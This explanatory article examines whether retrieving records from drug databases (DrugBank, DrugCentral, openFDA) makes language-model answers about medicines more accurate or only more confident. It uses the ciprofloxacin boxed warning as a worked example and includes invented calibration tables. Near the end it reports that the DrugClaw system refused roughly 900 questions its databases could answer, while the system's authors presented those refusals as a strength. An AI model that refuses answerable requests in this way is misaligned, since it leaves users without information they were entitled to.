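# Whether retrieval from drug databases makes language-model answers about medicines more reliable or only more confident

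## What do DrugBank, DrugCentral and openFDA contain, and how does a language model use them?

A large language model is a program that produces text a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment by how well it continues the text before it. Its information about medicines comes from the documents in its training data. When it answers a question about a dose or a side effect from that training alone, the result is called a closed-book answer. Such an answer may be correct, or it may contain a hallucination, which is an unsupported statement presented as fact and can read exactly like a correct one.

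The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which other software fetches text or data from an outside source and adds it to the model's input, next to the question, before the model answers. The fetched item, called a record here, may be a database row or a passage of official prescribing information. Only the input changes, not the model, so the benefit depends on which record the software fetches and how the model uses it. Developers hope the answers will be right more often, but some may only sound more confident.

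Medicines look like a good case for retrieval, because experts have already written down most of the needed facts and the general prose that models learn from covers those facts unevenly. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) searched Wikipedia articles and abstracts of biomedical papers for known facts about 574 drugs. They found 29% of the sampled indications (conditions a regulator has approved the drug to treat) but only 16% of the contraindications (conditions that rule the drug out). Their opening example of a contraindication is ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic, in people with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Whether a patient with this disease may take ciprofloxacin is harder to settle by lookup than it seems.

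### What the databases hold

DrugBank, first released in 2006, is strongest on how drugs act and how they affect one another. The University of Alberta and the company OMx Personal Health Analytics manage it jointly, and sales of commercial products help pay for the open version. In *DrugBank 6.0*, Knox, Wilson and colleagues (2023) count 1,413,413 drug–drug interactions, up from 365,984 in the previous version, along with 2,475 drug–food interactions and 4,939 targets, the proteins and other biological entities that drugs act on. An interaction entry identifies one drug as the subject and the other as the affected drug. It also includes one of twelve interaction types, a severity (minor, moderate or major) and the curators' advice on managing the combination. An evidence level of 1 means the information comes from a product monograph, the manufacturer's official description. Level 2 covers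 other credible sources with laboratory or clinical evidence.

Part of the growth in DrugBank's interaction total comes from a change that lets it link a drug to a whole category of drugs, or one category to another. Interactions now come from 151 therapeutic categories, though an entry specific to two drugs overrides a category-level one. A row may therefore rest on evidence about that pair or on a judgement about the class, and if a language model receives only the summary sentence, its input does not show which.

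DrugBank's curators check every day for new approvals and label changes in the United States, Canada and the European Union. The website is free, but under DrugBank's *Terms of Use*, academic researchers must apply for downloads and any commercial use requires a licence, so a company needs one to load the data into a chatbot. The same terms describe DrugBank as intended for research and learning, not as medical advice.

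DrugCentral, which dates from 2016, is the one with an explicit table of contraindications. Halip, Avram and colleagues, from the University of New Mexico, a chemistry institute in Timișoara and the company Expert Systems, describe it in *Exploring DrugCentral* (2023). It covers 4,959 active substances and pairs drugs with diseases, listing 11,775 indications, 27,671 contraindications and 2,542 off-label uses, meaning uses outside the approved ones. The pairs up to 2012 come from OMOP, a research project that standardised such data. After OMOP's successor restricted access, DrugCentral's curators extracted later pairs by hand from approved labels. The pairs are well suited to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given disease is among a drug's contraindications, but poorly suited to questions of degree, because they don't include how strong each contraindication is.

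Anyone can download all of DrugCentral for free without registering. In *DrugCentral 2021 supports drug discovery and repositioning*, Avram, Bologa and colleagues (2021) committed to adding new drugs as soon as regulators publish the approvals and to updating the marketing and patent status of most other drugs once a year. A developer who uses a downloaded copy won't get these updates until someone replaces it.

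openFDA is a different kind of thing. It is a data service of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which openFDA dates to 2 June 2014 and places in the agency's Office of Health Informatics. Software sends it a request through an application programming interface (API) and receives a machine-readable reply. Each kind of data has its own address, and openFDA requires every request to go to just one of them. Two of these collections matter most for questions about medicines, and they differ greatly in what they can support.

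One openFDA dataset contains the text of US drug labels, meaning the full prescribing information rather than the sticker on the bottle. It covers prescription and over-the-counter products, is divided into sections, and is updated weekly. It is the place to look up a dose for a patient with kidney disease or the exact wording of a warning. The text is official, but the FDA cautions in openFDA's *Drug Labeling Overview* that companies submit it, that the agency has neither altered nor verified the content in this form, and that it may differ from the approved labelling. The agency does not review most over-the-counter drugs at all.

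The other collection consists of adverse-event reports, accounts of something going wrong in a person who took a medicine. According to openFDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview*, the reports go back to 2004, are added quarterly and may lag by three months or more. One report can list five products and three reactions without linking any product to any reaction. Common drugs appear often simply because many people take them. A search for ciprofloxacin and myasthenia gravis could therefore show that people have reported the two together, but not whether the drug caused the harm or how often it does. Formula Bot's *OpenFDA*, a page from a vendor whose product queries the service, describes the data as public domain.

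These differences make it hard to rank the sources by authority alone. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used such a ranking in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, which describes a system that answers drug questions from dozens of databases. To score citations, they gave a weight of 1.0 to primary sources, 0.7 to curated knowledge bases such as DrugBank and 0.5 to secondary collections such as DrugCentral. Adverse-event reports get 1.0, the same as labels. That weight is defensible as a measure of how close a citation is to the original document, but it would be a poor measure of how much to believe the content, since nobody has verified most of those reports.

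### Where the ciprofloxacin warning sits

Bayer's *CIPRO (ciprofloxacin hydrochloride) tablet, for oral use* (2026) is the US label for the brand-name product, in the version effective 2 March 2026. Its Boxed Warning, the most prominent part of a US label, includes the instruction "Avoid CIPRO in patients with known history of myasthenia gravis" and refers to section 5.5, under Warnings and Precautions. Section 5.5 of PrescriberPoint's *Ciprofloxacin Prescribing Information*, a reposted label for a generic version, gives the reason: fluoroquinolones, the class that includes ciprofloxacin, partly block the signals between nerve and muscle.

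Labels also have a separate section headed Contraindications, where a programmer would naturally look. The summary at the head of the 2016 label for the tablets, on FDA's site, lists only two: known hypersensitivity to this group of antibiotics, and use with the muscle relaxant tizanidine. The 2022 label for the injection, also from the FDA, lists the same two, and neither list includes myasthenia gravis.

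Rayeed and colleagues go further than Bayer's wording when they write that patients with myasthenia gravis must not receive ciprofloxacin. They define a contraindication as a condition where the risk outweighs any possible benefit. Bayer's "avoid" is strong advice, but it still lets a doctor prescribe the drug, for instance when no other antibiotic will work. A good answer to the patient's question would say that doctors should avoid the drug in this disease because it can worsen muscle weakness, and that the label carries a boxed warning about this. Answering that the drug is not contraindicated would match the wording of the 2016 and 2022 Contraindications lists, but it could put the patient in hospital.

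### Getting the names to match

The software has to identify a drug before it can look it up. Acetaminophen and paracetamol are the American and international names for the same substance. A patient who types "paracetamol" into a system that searches US labels for that exact string may get nothing back, although the labels for acetaminophen contain the answer. Wang and colleagues compiled a table of equivalent names from DrugBank's synonyms, RxNorm and other curated identifiers, so that both words lead to the same entry. RxNorm is the National Library of Medicine's naming system for clinical drugs. Under the library's *RxNorm Terms of Service*, the standard names and codes are in the public domain, but the full dataset also contains proprietary vocabularies and requires a free licence.

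Cipro tablets, Bayer's brand of ciprofloxacin, contain ciprofloxacin hydrochloride, a salt. The label's data file has one code for the salt and another for ciprofloxacin, its active part. Matching products by the wrong code can miss half the labels or group products that should be kept separate. According to Halip and colleagues, DrugCentral removes the salt, so every form of atorvastatin calcium is listed under atorvastatin. But it lists some drugs in the form the patient swallows. For example, olmesartan medoxomil is listed under that name rather than under olmesartan, the substance it becomes in the body.

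Software must also match diseases. DrugCentral uses 1,467 different terms for contraindications, and 1,206 of them have a code in SNOMED, a standard medical vocabulary. Software that relies on SNOMED codes has to compare words for the other 261.

### Similarity search, exact lookup and tool calls

With the names settled, there are three common ways to bring a record to the model.

Similarity search treats the source as a pile of text. The developer first cuts the labels into passages, perhaps a few paragraphs each. A separate program, an embedding model, converts every passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question comes in, the same program converts it as well, and the system compares the question's vector **q** with each passage's vector **d**, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

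cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖)

A value near 1 means the two vectors point in almost the same direction. The system pastes the *k* passages with the highest values into the prompt, where *k* is a small number that the developer sets. Choi, Palumbo and colleagues (2024) give the standard pattern for this prompt in *MALADE*, a system for finding side effects in FDA labels. The passages come first, then the question, then an instruction to answer from those passages only and to indicate which of them support the answer.

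Similarity search tolerates loose wording, so a patient who writes about "my muscle weakness disease" has a fair chance of reaching the right paragraph. But it ranks passages by resemblance, and a passage can closely resemble a question without answering it. The adverse reactions section of the generic ciprofloxacin label in DrugCentral lists "Exacerbation of Myasthenia Gravis" with a pointer to section 5.5. That passage contains both the drug and the disease, so it should score well, but it gives no advice. The Boxed Warning also covers fluoroquinolones as a class, so a passage from the label of levofloxacin, another fluoroquinolone, could score nearly as high as the right one. Unless the developer sets a minimum score, the search always returns *k* passages, however poor the best match is.

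In exact lookup, a program picks the drug's name out of the question, converts it to the standard form and searches the database for the entry under that name. An openFDA request specifies a field and a term, such as the generic name field and "ciprofloxacin". The program then selects sections of the reply and passes them to the model. If the match is correct, the model won't receive the label for a different drug, such as levofloxacin.

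Two design choices determine whether the myasthenia gravis warning reaches the model. The first is how many labels the program retrieves. openFDA returns only one matching record unless the programmer asks for more, according to *How to use the API*, and ciprofloxacin has many labels, from different manufacturers and for different forms, including eye drops. Rayeed and colleagues guarded against this by searching under generic, substance and brand names and pooling up to five labels per drug. Even so, they found labels for only 472 of their 574 drugs.

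The other choice is which section of the label to retrieve. Full labels are long, so a system may send the model only the section whose heading fits the question. For ciprofloxacin, a lookup confined to Contraindications in the 2016 or 2022 label would return only hypersensitivity and use with tizanidine, and a model that followed its instructions would find no objection to treating the patient with myasthenia gravis. Sending the Boxed Warning as well fixes the error. A DrugCentral entry linking ciprofloxacin to myasthenia gravis would correctly advise against the drug, but it would overstate the warning by using "contraindicated" instead of "avoid", and it would omit the reason.

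Tool calls leave these choices to the model. The developer gives the model a description of the available databases and the required request format. The model then produces a structured request instead of a reply to the user, with fields such as the drug's name and the section wanted. Ordinary software recognises the request, runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model can then answer or make another request. Choi and colleagues describe this mechanism, with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o as the models and openFDA among the sources.

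The system that Wang and colleagues built, DrugClaw, takes the idea further. It runs on GPT-5-mini and has 57 working connections, openFDA, DrugBank and DrugCentral among them. One copy of the model plans which sources to consult. Another writes a short program for each query, which the system checks for forbidden operations and runs in isolation; if the program fails, a fixed retrieval routine takes over. In the fuller of its two database modes, a further copy then rates the evidence and the draft answer between 0 and 1, for completeness and source quality among other things. Writing ρ for the new rating and *r* for the previous round's score, the new score is

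*r*′ = ρ − λ · max(0, *r* − ρ)

where λ is a small constant, so that a round which makes matters worse incurs an extra penalty. At 0.7 or above the system stops and answers. Below that it tries once more, and if the second round also falls short it turns to a web search.

Tool calls are the most flexible arrangement, but they can fail on the ciprofloxacin question. A model might reasonably retrieve the Contraindications section first and get a short, official list that doesn't include myasthenia gravis. Retrieving the Boxed Warning as well would reverse the answer. Nothing in the list indicates that the warning exists, so whether the model makes a second request depends on whether it treats the first result as complete.

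## What is the difference between a more reliable answer and a more confident one?

Suppose the model reads only the Contraindications section and answers that a patient with myasthenia gravis can take ciprofloxacin. From training alone, it might have given that answer with 60% confidence. With an official list in its input, it might give it with 95%. The answer is still wrong, but a pharmacist who double-checks only the doubtful answers is now less likely to catch it. If the lookup had returned the Boxed Warning instead, the answer would probably have been right and the higher confidence justified. One case can't show which effect is typical of a retrieval system, because 95% confidence can't be checked against a single right or wrong answer. Finding the typical effect requires many questions with known answers and separate measures of accuracy and confidence.

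### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, so it depends on how researchers mark them. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of confidence in systems with retrieval, counted an answer as right if its text contained the reference answer. That rule would be dangerous for drug questions, because "not contraindicated" would be marked right when the reference answer is "contraindicated". Accuracy also depends on the answer key. If the key lists ciprofloxacin as contraindicated in myasthenia gravis, a strict marker would reject the more exact answer that doctors should avoid it. All the measures below are based on these marks, so marking mistakes affect them too.

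Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives 80% as its confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a model that always gives 70% as its confidence and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, though its accuracy is mediocre. A more accurate model can also be less well calibrated. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,000 medical exam questions, without retrieval. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy (90.4%) but fifth in calibration, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third in accuracy (88.6%) and first in calibration.

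Ranking, which statisticians call discrimination, is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence lacks this ability, so its confidence doesn't help a pharmacist decide which answers to check.

Developers publish accuracy far more often than calibration or ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports of nine recent model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Anyone building a drug assistant on these models therefore has to measure calibration themselves.

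### Percentage, probability and tone

The word "confidence" covers several different signals, and retrieval could move one without moving the others.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is a percentage that the model states. Boie and colleagues had each model answer the question, then showed it the answer and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the score is just more generated text. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), such scores may reflect a learned style of communication rather than the model's certainty. Models do seem to have a habitual range. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 or earlier on 2,522 US medical licensing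 questions. The typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100 for every model, although accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 89%.

The second signal is the probability that the model gives its answer. Each fragment of text, or token, has a probability given everything before it. For a question *x* and an answer *y* of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product

p(*y* | *x*) = p(*y*₁ | *x*) · p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) · … · p(*y*_T | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_(T−1))

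Long answers get small products, so researchers often take the *T*-th root before comparing them. Multiple-choice questions allow a simpler method. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, took the log probability *v*ᵢ of each option and rescaled the results to add up to 1:

P(*x*ᵢ) = exp(*v*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ)

The largest of these values serves as the model's confidence. It measures how strongly the model prefers one listed option over the others, so it can be high even when all of them are bad.

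In tests by Bentegeac and colleagues, token probabilities ranked answers much better than stated percentages did. When a right answer from GPT-4o was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher token probability about 87% of the time and the higher stated percentage about 70% of the time. But token probability also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probabilities of fixed answers from five open models in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, though the answers, and therefore their accuracy, had not changed. Retrieval puts a lot of new text before the answer, so a dose copied from a drug record may become very probable whether or not it is right for the patient.

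Most readers have to infer a model's confidence from its tone. A model can write that two drugs "may interact" or that they "interact", but neither statement gives a probability. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people judged how likely an answer was to be right from the model's explanation alone. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

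In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested how much confidence hedges such as "probably" reflect in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had each model answer the same question repeatedly, and measured its internal confidence in a sentence as the share of repeats that did not contradict it. They then averaged this confidence for each hedging phrase. The averages changed from one kind of task to another, and different phrases had similar averages. Most models kept the phrases in roughly the same order across tasks, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences, the rank correlation between tasks for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Readers therefore can't reliably convert a "probably" in a model's answer about drug interactions into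 a percentage.

Different measures of a model's confidence can vary widely for the same answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average token probability on the same questions. A finding that retrieval made a model "more confident" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which measure they used.

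### One hundred interaction questions

An invented example makes the measures easier to compare. A model answers 100 questions about whether two drugs interact, first closed book and then again with each of three retrieval systems. Each question has a known answer, and the model states its confidence each time. The example keeps the arithmetic short by allowing only two confidence levels in each run. A high-confidence error is a wrong answer given with confidence of at least 0.90.

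| | Closed book | Retrieval A | Retrieval B | Retrieval C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surer answers | 40 at 0.95, 35 right | 70 at 0.95, 66 right | 98 at 0.98, 70 right | 98 at 0.98, 82 right |
| Less sure answers | 60 at 0.62, 35 right | 30 at 0.55, 16 right | 2 at 0.50, none right | 2 at 0.50, none right |
| Accuracy | 70% | 82% | 70% | 82% |
| Mean confidence | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
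| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| High-confidence errors | 5 | 4 | 28 | 16 |
| Rise in confidence minus rise in accuracy | | −0.04 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

With retrieval A, the model gets 12 more questions right and its confidence rises slightly less than its accuracy, which is the result developers hope for. Sceptics fear a result like retrieval B, where the model gets no more questions right than before but gives 98% confidence for nearly all its answers. With retrieval C, the model is as accurate as with A and as confident as with B.

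### What each measure catches and misses

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the *N* answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. In each bin *B*ₘ it takes the gap between the share of right answers and the mean confidence, and it averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) · |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|

In the closed-book run, stated confidence is 95% for the 40 more confident answers, and 35 of them (87.5%) are right. For the other 60, stated confidence is 62% and 58.3% are right. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the answers, is 0.40 × 0.075 + 0.60 × 0.037 = 0.052.

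ECE ignores whether a model's confidence is above or below its accuracy, so an underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one. It also doesn't measure how serious the errors are. A model that gives every answer at 60% confidence and gets half of them right has an ECE of 0.10 but makes no high-confidence errors, so Boie and colleagues are wrong to write that an ECE of 0.10 translates into confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten.

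A model can also have a low ECE without its confidence scores being useful. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can reduce its calibration error to zero by giving its overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer. If a drug assistant got 82 of 100 answers right and attached "82%" to each, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help anyone tell which 18 were wrong. The paper also notes that calibration depends on both the model and the set of questions. Good calibration on widely used drugs therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on rare ones. Consistent with this, Boie and colleagues found an average ECE of 0.041 for questions about skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

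The choice of bins also affects the result, and bins with few answers are noisy. In Retrieval B and Retrieval C, one bin contains only two answers. If one of them had been right, the gap in that bin would have fallen from 0.50 to zero. For this reason, Ozaki and colleagues used adaptive calibration error, which sets the bins so that each holds the same number of answers.

The Brier score needs no bins. It compares each confidence *p*ᵢ directly with the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

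Brier score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A right answer at 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum of squared errors and a wrong one adds 0.9025, so confident errors are heavily penalized. Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* why a model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. If an answer's true chance of being right is *q* and the model states *p*, the expected score is *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*. This is lowest, and therefore best, at *p* = *q*, and misstating the chance by ε in either direction adds ε².

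The Brier score mixes the quality of the confidence with the difficulty of the questions, so even correct probabilities score badly when outcomes are hard to predict. Hoessly simulated a model of osteoporosis whose probabilities were generally 0.1 too high, and a perfect model of who smokes. The faulty model had the better median score, 0.064 compared with 0.168. It is therefore unsafe to compare Brier scores across different sets of drug questions.

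AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, with confidences *c*⁺ and *c*⁻. Then, counting a tie as half,

AUROC = P(*c*⁺ > *c*⁻) + ½ P(*c*⁺ = *c*⁻)

The closed-book run has 70 right and 30 wrong answers, which make 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 875 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 175, and the two tie in 1,050. Counting each tie as half, the score is (875 + 525) / 2,100 = 0.67. Retrieval B scores 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, because almost all its answers have the same confidence of 0.98.

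AUROC measures only how well a model's stated confidence ranks its correct answers above its incorrect ones, so it isn't affected when confidence rises but the ranking stays the same. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) compares two models that are both right 65% of the time, one always stating 65% confidence and the other always stating 99%. They have the same AUROC, but their calibration errors are 0 and 0.34. If retrieval raised a model's confidence from 65% to 99% without making it more accurate, its AUROC would not change.

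Counting high-confidence errors comes closest to measuring harm, though it requires an arbitrary confidence threshold and a sensible denominator. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a related measure, the fraction of wrong answers whose confidence is above a fixed level such as 80%. Retrieval A looks worse than the closed-book run by that measure, with 4 of 18 wrong answers above the threshold compared with 5 of 30. But Retrieval A made fewer errors both above and below the threshold, so the number of high-confidence errors per 100 questions is a better measure for drug safety.

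### More accurate and more overconfident at once

Retrieval can increase both accuracy and unearned confidence, as Retrieval C does. It corrects a net 12 answers, but its ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.15 because mean confidence rises by 22 points and accuracy by only 12.

The Brier score improves all the same, from 0.19 to 0.16, and someone who took it for a measure of calibration would draw the wrong conclusion. A decomposition from 1973 by Murphy, given in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023), explains the discrepancy. With *n*ₖ answers in group *k*, a stated confidence *p*ₖ, a share right *ȳ*ₖ and an overall accuracy *ȳ*,

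Brier score = (1/*N*) Σₖ *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *ȳ*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σₖ *n*ₖ(*ȳ*ₖ − *ȳ*)² + *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)

The first term is the calibration error, squared. The second, resolution, is larger when the groups differ more in accuracy, and it lowers the score. The third depends only on overall accuracy. For the closed-book run the sum is 0.003 − 0.020 + 0.210 = 0.193, and for Retrieval C it is 0.025 − 0.014 + 0.148 = 0.159. Calibration and resolution both got worse, so the whole improvement comes from the third term, which fell because fewer answers were wrong. A person who ignored the model's percentages and wrote "82%" beside every answer from Retrieval C would get a slightly better score, 0.148.

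Whether Retrieval C is an improvement in practice depends on who uses it. A patient who acts on every answer is better off, because 18 answers are wrong instead of 30. A pharmacist who looks up every answer given with less than 90% confidence and trusts the rest is worse off. Without retrieval, she checks 60 answers and lets 5 errors through. With Retrieval C, she checks only 2 and lets 16 through.

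ECE also conflates accuracy with confidence. Retrieval B and Retrieval C have identical stated percentages, but Retrieval C has a much lower ECE. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every answer has confidence *q* and the accuracy is *a*, then ECE = |*a* − *q*|. An overconfident model that gets more answers right will therefore look better calibrated, even if it assigns confidence no more carefully than before.

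They suggest comparing models at equal accuracy, for instance by giving more weight to the wrong answers of the more accurate one. When Retrieval C's answers are reweighted to 70% accuracy, its ECE is 0.26, almost the same as Retrieval B's. When Yang and colleagues applied the correction to pairs of smaller and larger open models, it reversed which of the two had the better ECE in 53% of comparisons for stated confidence. The same caution applies to comparing a model with and without retrieval, since the records are added to change its accuracy.

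### Confidence gained minus accuracy gained

A simpler figure goes straight to the question. Take the rise in mean confidence from the closed-book run to the run with retrieval, and subtract the rise in accuracy:

Δ = (mean confidence with retrieval − mean confidence closed book) − (accuracy with retrieval − accuracy closed book)

For Retrieval A, Δ is 0.078 − 0.12, or about −0.04. For Retrieval B it is 0.218 − 0, or 0.22, and for Retrieval C it is 0.218 − 0.12, or 0.10. A positive value means that confidence grew more than accuracy. Δ is the change in calibration in the large, a measure clinical statisticians already use, which Hoessly defines as the mean prediction minus the mean outcome. Δ needs no bins and, unlike ECE, shows the direction of the difference.

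Whether a Δ of 0.10 makes calibration better or worse depends on where the model started. The closed-book run was already overconfident by 5 points, so Retrieval C raised its overconfidence to 15. If the model had started out underconfident by 10 points, the same Δ would have brought its confidence in line with its accuracy.

Averages can also hide opposite changes in confidence. Suppose a second retrieval system gives the same 82 right and 18 wrong answers as the first, but its confidence is 20 points higher on the wrong ones and about 4 points lower on the right ones. Mean confidence and accuracy are the same for both systems, so Δ is too. The Brier score and the count of high-confidence errors can reveal the difference.

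## Does retrieval from drug sources raise accuracy on factual questions about medicines?

Calculating Δ requires measuring both confidence and accuracy, and researchers have measured accuracy far more often. In almost every comparison so far, a model with drug records in its input was more accurate than a closed-book model, but the gain ranges from about 4 percentage points to nearly 60. The size of the gain depends heavily on who wrote the questions and on whether the model received the right passage.

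### The right passage, the whole label or nothing

The cleanest comparison keeps the models and questions the same and changes only the input. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) did this in *FDARxBench*, with ten models and 17,223 questions about 700 FDA labels. A language model wrote the questions from passages of the labels. An automatic filter was meant to keep questions that bear on a decision, such as whether food changes the absorption of the painkiller Zorvolex, and drop ones such as whether the drug causes cancer in mice. The team checked the filter against three FDA reviewers' ratings of a sample of 50 questions.

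For 9,888 of the questions, the answer is in a single section of the label. Each model answered these questions closed book, then with the whole label, and then with only the passage the question came from. Another language model marked the answers against a reference. On average, the ten models got 22% right closed book, 53% with the whole label and 79% with the right passage. GPT-5.2, the newest GPT model in the test, got 29%, 54% and 82%.

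The choice of model hardly mattered when the input contained the right passage. All ten models scored between 78% and 82%, including a small Llama model that had scored 0.2% closed book, probably because it mostly declined to answer. The models scored 26 points lower when given the whole label, which contains the same passage along with about 45 others on average. On the 3,400 questions that need two sections of a label, the averages were 34%, 40% and 74%.

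A working system has to find the passage itself. Xiong and colleagues tested this step separately, without scoring answers. Their best search method gave equal weight to matching words and similar meaning. Its first result supplied 58% of the passages needed for the single-section questions, and its first ten results supplied 81%. On the first result, matching words alone supplied 56% and an embedding model alone supplied 42%. The 79% is therefore best read as an upper limit for systems that have to search.

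### Exam questions

Exam questions are a harder test of retrieval because examiners don't write them with a particular database in mind. *DrugRAG* (Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 141 multiple-choice questions from a preparation site for the US pharmacy licensing exam, marking the answers against the official key. Without retrieval, the models scored from 46% to 92%. Five of them answered again with retrieved evidence, and all five improved. In the table, 8B and 27B give the number of parameters in billions, a rough measure of a model's size.

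| Model | Closed book | With DrugRAG | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 67% | 21 | 39% |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B | 46% | 59% | 13 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 71% | 10 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 79% | 7 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 84% | 9 | 36% |

The weakest models gained the most points, but they also had the most errors to correct. Retrieval removed almost as large a share of errors for Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the five, as for Llama 3.1. These results don't show whether this holds for stronger models, because GPT-5 (92% closed book), o3 (89%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (87%) were not tested with retrieval.

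Retrieval raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by seven points, or about ten of the 141 questions. Kazemzadeh and colleagues report only the net change. Chance would hardly explain it if retrieval corrected ten answers and spoiled none, but easily could if retrieval corrected 25 and spoiled 15. Their significance tests compare the closed-book models with GPT-5 and don't cover the gains from retrieval.

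A bigger problem is that DrugRAG gets its evidence from Medical Chat, a specialised medical assistant that had itself scored 85% on the same 141 questions. o3 picks out three to six key terms from each question and these go to Medical Chat, which returns up to 200 words of evidence for the model under test. None of the five assisted models scored above 85%. The evidence may have contained facts that the models lacked, or it may simply have pointed to Medical Chat's own answer.

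Kazemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge a possible circularity here. They considered using openFDA, DrugCentral, DrugBank and RxNorm directly but decided against it because they judged that raw records lack the clinical synthesis that exam questions need. *DrugRAG* is therefore better evidence that a weak model benefits from a stronger model's help than that it benefits from a drug database.

DrugClaw, the system that queries dozens of databases, does draw on such records directly, and its gain on exam questions was smaller. Wang and colleagues tested it on 751 questions that mention a drug, taken from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. It got 92.0% right, compared with 88.4% for GPT-5-mini, the model it runs on, answering alone. Its lead over the best rival systems was 1.8 points, within the margin of error of about 2 points either way. On 512 questions about research abstracts,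 its lead was 2.9 points, also within the margin of error.

### Questions built from database rows

DrugClaw did much better on DrugAudit, a test that Wang and colleagues built themselves. They took rows from eight databases, including DrugCentral and openFDA's labels and adverse-event reports, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write 3,772 questions whose answers were exactly those rows. The main judge, Llama 3.1 70B, gave each answer one point for matching the reference, half a point for a partial match and zero otherwise.

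The fuller version of DrugClaw averaged 0.685, and a simpler version that makes a single pass through the databases averaged 0.656. GPT-5 alone averaged 0.401, and GPT-5-mini alone, the fairer baseline, averaged 0.268. Against that baseline, retrieval seems to have more than doubled the score.

Those averages leave out a lot of answers, however. For 47% of the fuller version's answers and 30% of the simpler version's, the judge's verdict came back in a form that the scoring program could not read. (With a second judge the figures were 50% and 35%.) Wang and colleagues dropped these answers from the average. GPT-5 alone lost almost none. If every dropped answer counts as wrong, the scores become

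fuller version: 0.685 × 0.53 ≈ 0.36
simpler version: 0.656 × 0.70 ≈ 0.46

The fuller version then scores below GPT-5, while the simpler one still scores above it. Wang and colleagues report the same reversal in their composite index, which also gives credit for good citations. On that index, the fuller version scores 0.504, GPT-5 scores 0.513 and the simpler version scores 0.548.

The pattern of refusals suggests that many of the dropped answers should be counted as wrong, though counting all of them that way sounds harsh. DrugClaw declined to answer 41% of the questions in its simpler version and 48% in its fuller one. Wang and colleagues present these refusals as a strength. Of the refusals with a readable verdict, 91% and 97% were correct, because the reference answer was also "no data". For the other systems the figure was 1% to 5%.

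Only 917 questions belong to the type with a "no data" answer, but the fuller version refused about 1,820 questions. Unless many questions of other types also had such answers, it refused roughly 900 questions that the databases could answer. Under the judge's instructions, those refusals are wrong. Hardly any wrong refusals appear among the readable verdicts, so nearly all of the 900 must be among the dropped verdicts.

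A rough correction would count those refusals as zero and assume that the other dropped answers were as good as the ones the judge scored. The fuller version would then average about 0.53 and the simpler one about 0.56. Both are well below the published scores but still about twice GPT-5-mini's score on its own.

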